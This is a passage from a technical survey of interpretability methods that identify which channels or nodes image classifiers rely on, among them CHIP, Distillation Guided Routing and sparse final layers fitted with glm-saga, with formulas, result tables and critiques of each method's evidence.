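The result makes it unlikely that the lists consist mainly of channels that don't affect the network's decisions. It provides less evidence about any one class, because mean accuracy combines all classes. For example, the test cannot confirm that a channel listed for lynx matters to lynx in particular rather than to cats in general. Random channels are also a weak control, because many of them may hardly respond to the images.

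An independent 2019 attempt to reproduce the work of Oramas and colleagues covered only the ablation on handwritten digits. One reviewer said its results broadly matched the original. The reproducers also tried networks with different numbers of filters and reported "tipping points", below which removing the selected channels made little difference. Another reviewer objected that the report never defined the term.

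### A test with a planted feature

Photographs come with no independent record of what an explanation should show, so Oramas and colleagues built an8Flower, a set of computer-generated images in which they control what separates the classes. They rendered a 3D plant model from 40 viewpoints, then cropped and rotated the results to get 1,000 images per class. In the single-6c version, six classes differ only in flower colour. In double-12c, the same six colours can appear on either the flower or the stem, which gives 12 classes. Every image has a mask marking the part whose colour determines the class.

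The score compares a heatmap with the mask. At a given threshold, the researcher keeps the pixels above it and divides the area they share with the mask by the area the two cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union. The final score is the area under the curve that the ratio traces as the threshold varies, in percent, averaged over five splits of the data. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually*, summarise the results:

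| Channels and heatmap | single-6c | double-12c |
|---|---|---|
| μ-lasso, enlarged activation maps | 16.8 | 16.1 |
| μ-lasso, guided backpropagation | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| μ-lasso, modified guided backpropagation | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 | 19.7 |

Grad-CAM weights channels by their gradients on the given image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of it. The "guided" versions combine either method with guided backpropagation. The modification in the third row removes a grid-like artefact that appears when a network skips pixels between filter positions.

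The μ-lasso has the best score in both columns. The first three rows use the same selected channels, yet their scores differ by 5.7 points on single-6c and 7.1 on double-12c. The best row leads its closest competitor outside the method by only 2.6 and 3.5 points. So how the heatmap is drawn affects the score more than how the channels are chosen. With enlarged activation maps, which are as coarse as Grad-CAM's, the selected channels score below Grad-CAM on one dataset and above it on the other. With ordinary guided backpropagation, they score 1.4 and 2.5 points above Guided Grad-CAM.

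A mask also tests only location. Any channel that responds to the colour of the flower will light up the right region, even if the rest of the network ignores that channel. The an8Flower dataset does identify which part of the image carries the class information, which an outline of the whole object does not. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to its own synthetic dataset, marking the object and its distinguishing features separately and scoring heatmaps by precision and recall.

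### Fitting the network's output with CHIP

Cui and colleagues build intervention into the regression by switching channels on and off. They adapted the idea from LIME, in which patches of an image are hidden to measure the effect on the prediction. They place a gate, either open or closed, after every channel of one layer and leave the other layers unchanged. For each trial, they draw the number of open gates uniformly at random and then choose which gates to open, so on average half the channels are off.

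For image $X_s$ and gate pattern $d_n$, they record the pooled activations $z_{s,n}$ after the gates, with zeros for the closed channels, and the network's prediction $g^c(X_s, d_n)$ for class $c$. They also record $f^c(X_s)$, the prediction of the intact network. The weights for class $c$ then solve

$$\min_{w_c}\; \tfrac12 \sum_n h(d_n) \sum_s f^c(X_s)\,\big[\,w_c\, z_{s,n} - g^c(X_s,d_n)\,\big]^2 + \lambda\, \lVert w_c \rVert_1$$

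The term in square brackets is the error of a linear model that predicts the gated network's output from the channels that are still active. The formula doesn't use the true labels. Two factors weight each squared error.

The factor $f^c(X_s)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class for that image. An image to which the network gives a 90% probability of sheep counts 90 times as much in the regression for sheep as one to which it gives 1%. A goat that the network mistakes for a sheep counts as a sheep, which is right if the aim is to explain the network. But this weighting leaves the regression with little information about channels whose activity is evidence against a class. For example, a channel for goats' beards is active mainly in photographs with a low sheep probability, which have little influence on the regression. The μ-lasso gives every image equal influence, so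 it can assign such a channel a negative weight.

The factor $h(d_n)$ measures closeness to the intact network:

$$h(d_n) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_n - \mathbf{1}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Because the gates are 0 or 1, the squared distance equals the number of closed gates. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which has 512 channels, a $\sigma^2$ of 100 gives a trial with 10 closed gates a factor of 0.90 and a trial with 256 closed gates a factor of 0.08, so heavily damaged networks still affect the weights. If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the factors are 0.37 and less than a billionth. Nearly all the information then comes from trials with few closed gates, and only about 2% of trials have ten or fewer. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore determines whether the weights describe small changes to the working network or its behaviour with large parts missing. Cui and colleagues do not report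 the value they used.

They ran about 100 gate patterns per image on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, or roughly 128 million perturbed networks per layer. A class with 1,300 images supplies 130,000 trials for estimating 512 weights, so random noise in the estimates is probably a minor problem. A poor match between the linear model and the network would be a larger problem, and more trials would not fix it.

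### The three update steps

The objective is convex and separates by class. To solve it, Cui and colleagues split the weights into two copies, $w$ for the fit and $m$ for the penalty, and require the copies to agree. A third vector, $q$, keeps track of the disagreement. Three updates then alternate:

$$w \leftarrow \Big(\sum_{s,n} f^c h\, g^c\, z^T + \rho\,(m + q)\Big)\Big(\sum_{s,n} f^c h\, z z^T + \rho I\Big)^{-1}$$

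$$m \leftarrow \text{soft}\!\left(w - q,\; \tfrac{\lambda}{\rho}\right)$$

$$q \leftarrow q - (w - m)$$

The first update is a regression with a squared penalty that pulls $w$ towards $m + q$ instead of towards zero. The second applies soft thresholding, the shrink-or-zero rule of the lasso. The third adjusts $q$ so that the next round pulls the copies closer together. The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the pull, which affects the method's speed but not its solution. The method suits this problem because it computes the large sums over trials only once.

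A single standardised channel with an unpenalised weight of 3.0 illustrates the steps. With $\lambda = 0.6$, $\rho = 1$, and $m$ and $q$ starting at zero, the first round gives $w = 1.5$, $m = 0.9$ and $q = -0.6$. The second round gives $w = m = 1.65$ and the third gives $w = m = 2.025$. Both approach 2.4, the value that soft thresholding gives directly. If the unpenalised weight is −0.5 instead, the first three values of $w$ are −0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625, while $m$ stays exactly zero.

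The exact zeros are in $m$, while the corresponding entries of $w$ only approach zero. The published algorithm returns the fitted weights but does not specify whether to use $m$ or $w$. This may be why Cui and colleagues, when they compare classes, also count the channels whose weight exceeds a thousandth of the largest weight.

### Maps, localisation and shared channels

To explain an image, Cui and colleagues multiply each channel's grid of activations by its weight for the class and add up the grids:

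$$\tilde{A}^c = \sum_k w_c^k A_k$$

The result is a coarse map of where the evidence for the class lies. Grad-CAM builds its map from the same kind of sum, but it takes the weights from a single image, while CHIP takes them from the whole training set. To get finer detail, Cui and colleagues multiply the map from the last convolutional layer, point by point, by a map from the first. This requires a separate regression for each layer but doesn't require retraining the network.

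In the CHIP researchers' example images, Grad-CAM's map for "lemon" extends onto a banana, while CHIP's stays on the lemon. In earlier layers, where Grad-CAM was not intended to work, it highlights the background around zebras, while CHIP highlights the zebras. The researchers chose these examples, so the comparison is more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

The numerical test measures how well each map locates the object. On 50,000 validation images, Cui and colleagues cut each map at a threshold, draw a box around the largest remaining region, and compare it with a box drawn by people. They search for the best threshold separately for each method, and they count an answer as correct only if the class is right and the box matches well enough. They apply every method to the same VGG16 network.

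| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| CHIP | 51.45% | 40.16% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.47% | 46.35% |
| Backpropagation | 61.11% | 51.43% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.01% |

Backpropagation here means a map of the class score's gradient at each pixel, and c-MWP is a method that passes attention down from the class to the image. VGG16 assigns the wrong class to 30.12% of the images, so no method's top-1 error can be lower than that. Among the images that VGG16 classifies correctly, CHIP misplaces the box in about 31% and Grad-CAM in about 38%. CHIP locates objects more accurately, but a map can outline an object well without showing what the network used to classify it.

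Cui and colleagues also compared the channel lists for three classes, bullfrog, tree frog and zebra, in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. The two frogs share more of their ten highest-weighted channels than tree frog and zebra do, and the same holds when the lists include every channel weighted above a thousandth of the largest weight. Tree frog and zebra share almost none of their top ten, which is what chance would produce, since two random lists of ten out of 512 channels would share 0.2 channels on average. The overlap between the frogs is more informative because it suggests that the regression finds something stable. However, the shared pattern could be a frog's skin or the pond it sits in, and a regression on the labels would probably find the same overlap.

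These lists rank channels by weight alone. Cui and colleagues don't mention standardising the activations, so a channel's rank depends partly on the scale of its activations.

CHIP gives no value for $\lambda$ and reports no test of how the lists or maps change with it. It also doesn't report how well the linear model predicts the perturbed networks, which would be the most direct check on the weights. The method assumes that a class's prediction will fall sharply once its important channels are blocked, but the paper never tests this by blocking the channels on its final lists. The older μ-lasso paper has better evidence on this point, even though its regression involves no intervention.

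### Labels and outputs as targets

The μ-lasso fits the dataset's labels and leaves out the network's last layers, so it can't establish which channels the network uses to decide on a class. If the last layer were replaced by another, even one with random weights, the recorded responses and the labels would stay the same. The regression would therefore select the same channels for sheep, although the network would now decide on sheep differently. The selected channels are still a reasonable first guess at what a trained network uses, because training tends to make the network rely on predictive channels, but confirming the guess requires an ablation.

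The same limit applies to wrong decisions. When the network classifies a goat as a sheep, the μ-lasso explains the decision with the channels that normally accompany true sheep. If a rarely used channel caused the mistake, it is unlikely to be among them.

Replacing the labels with the network's own predictions would only partly solve the problem. The regression results would then change if the last layer were replaced, but the regression would still use undisturbed images. A grass channel that later layers ignore would still rise and fall with the network's sheep probability. Separating the channel's effect from the sheep's requires changing the channel while the sheep stays in the picture, as CHIP's gates do.

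What CHIP assumes in return is that the channels' effects add up. Its linear model gives each channel a fixed effect per unit of activation, whatever else is switched on. In VGG16, non-linear layers follow the last convolutional layer, so the assumption can fail badly there. Consider one image and three channels, each with an activation of 1. The network uses the first two and ignores the third. In one version of the network the two are substitutes, so the output is 1 if either is on. In the other, both are necessary, and the output is 1 only if both are on. Drawing gate patterns as CHIP does, and fitting without a penalty or closeness factor, gives these weights:

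| | Substitutes | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output from removing channel 1 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of channel 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Weight of channel 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Weight of channel 3 (ignored) | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The first channel gets a larger weight in the network that works without it than in the network that needs it. Both weights are calculated correctly, but each is an average over many random patterns of active channels. In those patterns, a substitute channel is often the only one left on, so it affects the output, while a necessary channel often has no effect because its partner is off. The weight therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of removing the channel from the intact network.

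The ignored channel gets a small weight because its gate is correlated with the others. CHIP draws the number of open gates first, so the first two gates are more likely to be open when the third is. The regression would correct for this completely if the network were additive, but here the linear model is wrong, and some of its error ends up in the third channel's weight. Besides shortening the list of channels, an L1 penalty would probably remove a weight this small. Differences between images can affect the weights in the same way, because the regression pools gate patterns across photographs with a lot of grass and photographs with little.

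Pooling adds a further mismatch, because CHIP gives a channel the same weight wherever its pattern appears in the image, while the first fully connected layer of VGG16 has separate weights for each of 49 positions. CHIP would therefore give a single weight to a pattern that supports a class at the centre of the image and counts against it at the edge.

In a network like ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's pooled activations, plus a constant. CHIP fits probabilities, which are not additive in the activations because of the softmax. Fitting the scores with a constant term and no penalty would recover the final layer's weights, which anyone with access to the network can read directly.

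## Sparse gates learned for one image or one class

CHIP's regression assumes that the effects of channels add up. Gates inside the network don't need this assumption, because the gated signal still passes through all the later layers. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) train such gates on a single image, using a method they call Distillation Guided Routing. Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Here the small model is the original network with most of its channels switched off.

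### Training gates on a single image

Each channel $k$ of the frozen network gets a gate $g_k$. For one image, the gates solve

$$\min_{g \ge 0}\; -\sum_i p_i \log q_i(g) \;+\; \lambda \sum_k g_k$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact network gives class $i$, and $q_i(g)$ is the probability that the gated network gives it. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. As in CHIP, the true label doesn't appear, so the gates preserve the network's mistakes. Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's activations and feed later layers values unlike any they normally receive.

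Writing $L$ for the cross-entropy, the gradient for one gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_k} + \lambda\, \text{sign}(g_k)$$

All gates start at 1, which makes the gated network identical to the original, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Only the sparsity penalty affects the first step, and it lowers every gate by the same amount. The output then starts to drift from the original, and the cross-entropy gradient pushes up the gates of the channels that would bring it back.

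Wang and colleagues run 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image, with $\lambda = 0.05$, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step over into the next. After each step they clip the gates to between 0 and 10, so any gate that has gone negative is set to exactly zero and closes.

These settings affect the length of the list. If a channel has no effect on the output, only the penalty acts on its gate, which takes 29 steps to fall from 1 to 0. Training stops at step 30, just after these gates close. A steady upward push one fifteenth as strong as the penalty is enough to keep a gate open until then. At the true minimum, the penalty would close any gate whose upward push was weaker than the penalty, so a longer run would probably keep fewer channels.

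Gates can exceed 1 so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones. Suppose two channels contribute 2.0 and 1.0 to a class score. Closing the second gate and raising the first to 1.5 keeps the score at 3.0, while the sum of the gates falls from 2 to 1.5. The penalty is therefore lower when a strong channel is amplified than when a weak one is kept. If gates could not exceed 1, closing the second would lower the score to 2.0. A drawback is that the remaining channels may run at strengths they never have in the original network.

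Wang and colleagues choose the gates from the step with the lowest total loss, considering only those of the 30 steps that leave the top prediction unchanged. If no step qualifies, they set all gates back to 1. They check the prediction with the learned gate values in place, so the same channels might not give the same prediction at their normal strength.

### Comparison with greedy pruning

In their main test, Wang and colleagues learn a new set of gates in VGG16 for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compare the gates with two greedy methods, one that ranks channels by the size of their weights and one that ranks them by the size of their activations. Each method repeatedly removes the lowest-ranked 2% and re-ranks the rest until the top prediction changes. The supplementary material adds tests on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, and on ResNet-50,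 with gates only at the outputs of its 16 blocks.

| Network | Method | Share kept | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Learned gates | 13.51% | 88.54% | 89.99% |
| VGG16 | Greedy, by weights | 89.23% | 85.42% | 89.99% |
| VGG16 | Greedy, by activations | 88.77% | 84.85% | 89.99% |
| AlexNet | Learned gates | 22.43% | 77.21% | 78.65% |
| AlexNet | Greedy, by weights | 93.20% | 73.68% | 78.65% |
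| AlexNet | Greedy, by activations | 88.13% | 71.71% | 78.65% |
| ResNet-50 | Learned gates | 12.02% | 89.14% | 92.58% |
| ResNet-50 | Greedy, by activations | 72.32% | 87.32% | 92.58% |

Top-1 accuracy on VGG16 is 70.79% for the full network and for all three methods. The selection rule guarantees this match by rejecting every set of channels that changes the top prediction, so the match is not evidence for any of the methods. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest scores, is more informative because the rule does not constrain the other four classes. The gates reduce top-5 accuracy by 1.45 points while removing far more channels than the greedy methods do.

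Even so, checking the gates on the same image they were fitted to is a weak test. VGG16 has 4,224 channels, so the method fits 4,224 numbers to the output for one image, and many different sets of channels could probably pass.

The gap between 13.51% and about 89% also overstates the advantage of learning the gates. The greedy methods stop when the prediction first changes, after about six rounds, while gate training can continue past that point and restore the original prediction at a later step. The greedy methods also can't amplify the channels they keep. The comparison does show that a channel with small weights or activations is not always safe to remove.

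### Removing the critical channels

Wang and colleagues call the channels with open gates critical. To test their importance, they switch off each image's critical channels in the full network, starting with those with the largest gates. Removing the top 1% of critical channels lowers top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. On VGG16, an average image has about 570 critical channels, so the top 1% is about six channels, or 0.13% of the network. Removing all the critical channels brings accuracy close to zero.

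A drop this large from removing so few channels is the best evidence for the method, since the gates were trained to preserve the output, not to find channels whose removal would damage it. It is less clear that the channels are specific to the decision, because the six can come from any layer and almost every image may need some of the early ones. Wang and colleagues also try removing the channels with the smallest gates first, but they report no control with random channels or with another image's critical channels. Khakzar and colleagues later found that such gates can select neurons that are inactive on the image.

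### What the gates of different images have in common

Wang and colleagues compare gates across images. In VGG16's early layers, the gates differ little between classes, but in the later layers they form clusters that increasingly match the classes. The gates also separate different kinds of picture within a class. For tench, a fish, one cluster has side views and another has anglers holding their catch. For 100 classes, paid raters compared these groupings with ones based on the activations of the last pooling layer. They judged the gate-based groupings more consistent in 52% of comparisons and the activation-based ones in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest.

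A second comparison uses adversarial images, which have been altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network choose a wrong class. When a photograph of a tabby cat is altered so that the network classifies it as a car wheel, the early gates resemble those of the original photograph, while the late gates resemble those of real car wheels. The late gates therefore follow the network's decision rather than the picture's visible content. This is partly a result of the method, which trains the gates to preserve the decision. But the contrast is strong enough to detect attacks. A classifier trained on the gates of one real and one altered image per class distinguished real from altered images in new pairs with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9.

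### From one image to a class

One way to get a list of channels for a class is to combine the gates of its images. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) argues that the routing paths of different images can't be aggregated directly. *DRNet* (2019) nevertheless trains gates for 100 images per class with the same settings and averages them for each class. To tell two classes apart, it runs only the channels whose average gate is above a threshold for at least one of the two.

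With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a third of the channels is enough to tell most pairs of classes apart. For planes and trucks, keeping 33% of the channels lowers accuracy only from 99.00% to 98.85%. Cats and dogs need 40%, and accuracy falls from 92.85% to 92.20%. The threshold for keeping a channel is only 0.006, so a gate of 0.6 on one image out of 100 is enough. The list for a class is therefore closer to all the channels that any of its images used than to the channels they share. Choosing between two classes is also much easier than choosing among ten.

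Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, average the objective instead of the gates. One set of gates has to work for all the images of a class at once:

$$\min_{g}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \text{BCE}\big(p_c(x),\, q_c(x; g)\big) + \lambda \sum_k |g_k|$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the sigmoid of the original network's score for class $c$, $q_c(x;g)$ is the same for the gated network, and BCE is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no decision:

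$$\text{BCE}(a,b) = -a\log b - (1-a)\log(1-b)$$

The image set $D$ contains about 1,000 images of the class and equally many from other classes, which the researchers redraw for each pass. Without the other classes, gates that produced a high sheep score on every image would fit well. Training takes five passes with $\lambda = 0.05$. The researchers keep the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave less than half of the network active.

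Averaging the objective over images treats rare patterns differently from averaging gates learned separately for each image. If one sheep photograph in ten shows curled horns, a horn channel improves the fit on only about one image in twenty of $D$, but opening its gate adds as much to the penalty as opening any other. The shared gates therefore favor channels that are useful for much of the class, and the horn gate can close even though it would stay open on every horned sheep if each image had its own gates.

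The sigmoid also leaves the other classes' scores out of the objective. In the earlier worked example, sheep scored 3.0 and goat 2.4. If closing some gates left sheep at 3.0 but raised goat to 5.0, the network would choose goat, but the sigmoid's output for sheep would stay the same. The original method's probability for sheep would fall, because it depends on all the scores.

Wang, Hu and Su find that related classes have similar gates. They also draw heatmaps from the class's subnetwork instead of the full network, and measure how often the heatmap misplaces the object. On VGG16, the error falls from 48.01% to 44.21% for a plain gradient map and from 49.21% to 46.94% for Grad-CAM. Across six ways of drawing heatmaps and three networks, the error falls in 16 of 18 cases. Both exceptions are on ResNet-50, and one is Grad-CAM, whose error rises from 42.63% to 45.14%. Removing channels tends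 to concentrate heatmaps on the object, perhaps by removing background channels that the network had used. The paper describes the subnetworks' accuracy as comparable to the full network's, but reports neither that accuracy nor the share of channels kept. Those figures would be more direct evidence than the heatmaps.

### Predicting which activations to keep

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, train a second network to predict from the classifier's activations which ones to keep. This is meant to address two problems they see in earlier per-image methods. After scoring, those methods keep the same share of the network for every image, although some images need more than others. They also make very different selections for images of the same class.

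The predictor first compresses the activations of each layer to a common grid size. A shared network then scores all layers together, so that class information from late layers can influence the choices in early ones. A decoder for each layer expands the scores to the layer's original size and rounds them to 0 or 1. The mask has a separate value for each position in a channel, so it can keep a channel in one corner of the image and remove it elsewhere. After training, a new image needs one pass through the predictor instead of 30 gradient steps.

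The training loss combines the cross-entropy between the masked and original predictions with the sum of the squared mask values. The zeros in the mask come from rounding, not from the squared penalty. Because each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1, the penalty equals the number of activations kept.

Lin, Bao and colleagues test the predictor on AlexNet and VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, using ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR-10 size. They set the earlier methods to keep the same average share as the predictor.

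| Measure | Network | Predicted masks | Distillation Guided Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | AlexNet | 99.18% | 97.93% |
| Accuracy | VGG-11 | 99.74% | 99.95% |
| Mean loss of confidence | AlexNet | 9.71 points | 51.99 points |
| Mean loss of confidence | VGG-11 | 23.80 points | 94.20 points |
| Overlap within a class | AlexNet | 59.96% | 19.36% |
| Overlap within a class | VGG-11 | 58.04% | 27.38% |

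The accuracies should be read with caution because the unmasked networks score above 99.9% in this test, while AlexNet reached 55.81% on full-size ImageNet pictures in Wang and colleagues' tests. The networks had probably seen these images in training, or the accuracy measures something else.

The methods differ more clearly in confidence. With Distillation Guided Routing, VGG-11 still predicts the right class but loses almost all of its original confidence. This may be because a fixed share and an on-or-off mask remove the amplification that the original gates used.

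The overlap is the intersection over union of two images' masks. Lin, Bao and colleagues aimed for high overlap within a class, but high overlap doesn't show that the shared activations are specific to that class, because a predictor that gave every image the same mask would score 100%. Comparing masks between classes would show whether they are specific, and the closest evidence is mixed. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the predictor's scores vary less within a class than the original activations do. Between classes, the scores vary 17% more than the activations in the third layer, almost the same amount in the fifth, and 26% less in the first.

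Setting a separate share for each image helps less than the motivation suggests. On the same network and dataset, it raised accuracy from 76.97% with one share for all images to 77.12%. It reduced the mean loss of confidence more noticeably, from 17.70 to 14.40 points.

Lin, Bao and colleagues build a class explanation from the masks by keeping the activations that appear in more than a chosen share of them, such as 70%. They then apply this common mask to other images of the class, where it preserves confidence better than common masks built from the earlier methods. The number of images used to build it makes little difference, which is expected if the predictor gives nearly the same mask to every image of the class.

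### Binary masks on newer networks

Recent work mostly uses masks that are strictly on or off during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, developed the common method on small language models. Each node, the counterpart of a channel, has a learned number and is on when that number is above a threshold. The loss adds a count of active nodes to the task error. This method found much smaller sets of nodes than choosing them by their gradients. The image studies that follow it use the slope of a sigmoid to get a gradient through the on/off switch, whereas hard-concrete gates use random noise.

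*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) applies such masks to the channels of image classifiers trained by federated learning. In this method, several clients train copies of a network on their own images and a server averages the weights. If the clients have very different mixtures of classes, the averaged network can fail completely on some classes. In the main experiment, the network has 448 channels and almost all of the clients' weights are zero. The averaged network reaches 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but classifies no cats or deer correctly. With only 41 channels active, it classifies every cat correctly, and with only 32, it does the same for deer. The masks for the ten classes keep between 24 and 47 channels each, and with each mask the network correctly classifies at least 99.9% of the images in that class.

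The paper concludes that the network still contains working structure for the failed classes but doesn't use it. The masks are weak evidence for this because their score counts only images of the target class, so a masked network that labelled every image "cat" would also get 100%. A new final layer fitted to the same frozen channels is better evidence, because it reaches 64.7% over all ten classes. But a mask that lets the network recognise every cat doesn't explain the network's own decisions, because the unmasked network doesn't recognise any cats.

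The removal results are more useful for classes the network can recognise. Removing the 36 ship channels lowers accuracy on ships from 81.0% to zero. On the clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST, 30 channels are sufficient to recognise 99.4% of bags, but they are not necessary, since removing them only lowers accuracy on bags from 96.5% to 81.3%.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that masks trained on labels can teach a network a new task by choosing which parts of it to keep. Zhang trained masks to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, which the original network doesn't do. The masks were correct on 92.9% of new images with 19.0% of the nodes active and no weights changed. With random labels, which contain no rule, they stayed near chance.

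Zhang's main experiments use DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and take the network's own decisions as the target. The network has 74,160 nodes, most of which are a single number computed for each patch of the image. The objective compares the class's score with that of its strongest rival, so it would reflect the score for "goat" rising above the score for "sheep". Nodes outside the mask are set to their average activation instead of zero.

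Transformers rescale their activations at many points, so removing some nodes automatically amplifies the remaining ones, much as gates above 1 do in Distillation Guided Routing. Zhang prevents this by limiting the rescaling to what the intact network would apply to the same image. Masks trained on labels without this limit lost 22.6 points of accuracy when Zhang imposed it, so they had depended heavily on the amplification.

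For 100 ImageNet classes, the trained masks agree with their networks on 89–90% of images in test sets where half the images show the class. Random sets of nodes of the same size agree on at most 67.9%. To compare the original network with pruned versions, Zhang trims the masks to a common level of agreement. The trimmed masks for the original network keep an average of 15.0% of the nodes per class.

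That share depends strongly on the training choices. In a test on 20 classes, doubling the penalty halved it, from 15.1% to 7.5%, with agreement matched in the same way. Showing all the images of the class before the others, instead of shuffling them, gave smaller and slightly less accurate masks. The selected nodes also vary between runs, even when the images are shown in the same order. Two such runs selected about the same number of nodes, but shared 65% of the nodes that appeared in either. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of masks rather than the particular nodes in them.

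The best evidence for the masks comes from a test that was not used to train them. Zhang set 70% of the original network's weights to zero, which harms some classes much more than others, and then restored some of the removed weights for one class at a time. Restoring weights between nodes in the class's own mask undid 93% of the damage, measured as the total drop in the classes' log-probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' masks or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Removing the weights had cut accuracy on the American alligator, the most damaged class, from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights within its own mask brought it back to 92%.

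## Sparse final layers fitted to an unchanged network

Gates switch off channels but leave the network's final layer unchanged. Wong and colleagues keep every channel of the trained network and replace its final layer with a newly fitted one in which most weights are zero. They call the original a dense decision layer and the replacement a sparse one.

### Fitting the new layer

These methods first run every training image through the network and record its pooled activations. The activations stay fixed, so the new final layer can be fitted by regressing the true labels on them with an elastic net penalty. The old final layer's weights are not used.

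Fitting the path is difficult mainly because ImageNet has over a million training images and the path has 100 penalty strengths. The standard software, glmnet, took almost 13 hours to fit a path to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues' solver, glm-saga, took 33 minutes, though it ran on a graphics card and glmnet ran on an ordinary processor. glm-saga fits the ImageNet path in about six hours.

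Each step of glm-saga uses a small batch of images:

$$w \leftarrow S\big(w - \gamma\,(g_{new} - g_{old} + \bar g)\big)$$

Here $g_{new}$ is the gradient of the fit on this batch, $g_{old}$ is the gradient from the last time the same images were used, $\bar g$ is the average of the stored gradients over all images, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The function $S$ applies the elastic net's soft thresholding and division. As the weights settle, $g_{new}$ and $g_{old}$ become nearly equal, so the noise from the choice of batch cancels and the step size doesn't have to shrink. Storing full gradients would take two million numbers per image. But in a linear layer the gradient is the prediction error for each class times the activations, so the solver stores only the 1,000 errors for each image.

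Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer on the path whose accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images is within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, this leaves about 20 to 30 channels per class instead of 2,048, and test accuracy falls from 74.03% to 72.24%. Making the list much shorter loses more accuracy. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) used the same solver on unchanged ResNet-50 channels and allowed an average of at most five per class. Accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 76.1% for their dense network.

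### The largest weights of a dense layer

A simpler way to get a short list is to keep the dense layer and read off its largest weights. Wong and colleagues test this by measuring accuracy with only each class's ten largest weights by absolute value, and then with all the weights except those ten.

| Network | Final layer | All weights | Top 10 only | Without top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
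| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Wide network, ImageNet | Dense | 77.07% | 72.42% | 48.75% |
| Wide network, ImageNet | Sparse | 73.48% | 73.45% | 0.91% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | Dense | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | Sparse | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
| ResNet-50, ten kinds of scene | Dense | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% |
| ResNet-50, ten kinds of scene | Sparse | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |

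The robust network is one that Wong and colleagues trained on adversarial images.

In the standard ImageNet network, keeping only the dense layer's ten largest weights for each class lowers accuracy by more than 15 points, but removing those ten and keeping the other 2,038 lowers it only slightly. Many small terms can add up to more than a few large ones. If the top ten channels each add 0.5 to a class score and the others each add 0.004, the top ten add 5.0 in total and the others add about 8.2. A list of the ten largest weights would then leave out the channels that contribute most of the score.

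The problem is worse in a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With only the top five features of its dense final layer, accuracy is 53.10%, close to guessing. Without those five, it is 91.28%, almost the same as for the full layer. With the sparse layer, accuracy is 90.37% using only the top five features and 50.92% without them.

The dense list doesn't always fail this badly. In the wide network, its channels alone reach 72.42% accuracy, down from 77.07%. On the ten kinds of scene, they lose no accuracy, but the remaining channels alone don't lose much either, so other channels carry the same information. Ranking channels by average contribution instead of weight might also summarise the dense layer better.

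Part of the contrast follows from the design. The penalty concentrates the weights, and removing ten channels from a list of 20 to 30 leaves far fewer than removing ten from 2,048. The comparison therefore shows that a short list can summarize a sparse layer well and a dense layer poorly, but not that the sparse layer's channels are the ones the dense layer relied on.

Recent work on concept bottleneck models has the same problem. These classifiers first score an image for named concepts, such as stripes, and then compute the class from those scores. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, still use glm-saga for the second step. They object that if nothing limits how many concepts contribute, the most important ones can add much less than the rest combined. They attribute this to leakage, in which concept scores carry information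 about the class that has nothing to do with the concept's name. A final layer with many inputs can combine this information across scores, so limiting the number of concepts per decision limits the leakage.

*CI-CBM* (2026), on classifiers that learn new classes over time, uses one image to illustrate the difference between sparse and dense final layers. Under a dense layer, each top-ranked concept contributes little and the remaining concepts dominate. On Tiny ImageNet, the sparse version scored about 48.6% accuracy and the dense one about 47%.

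### Can people predict the classifier's choice?

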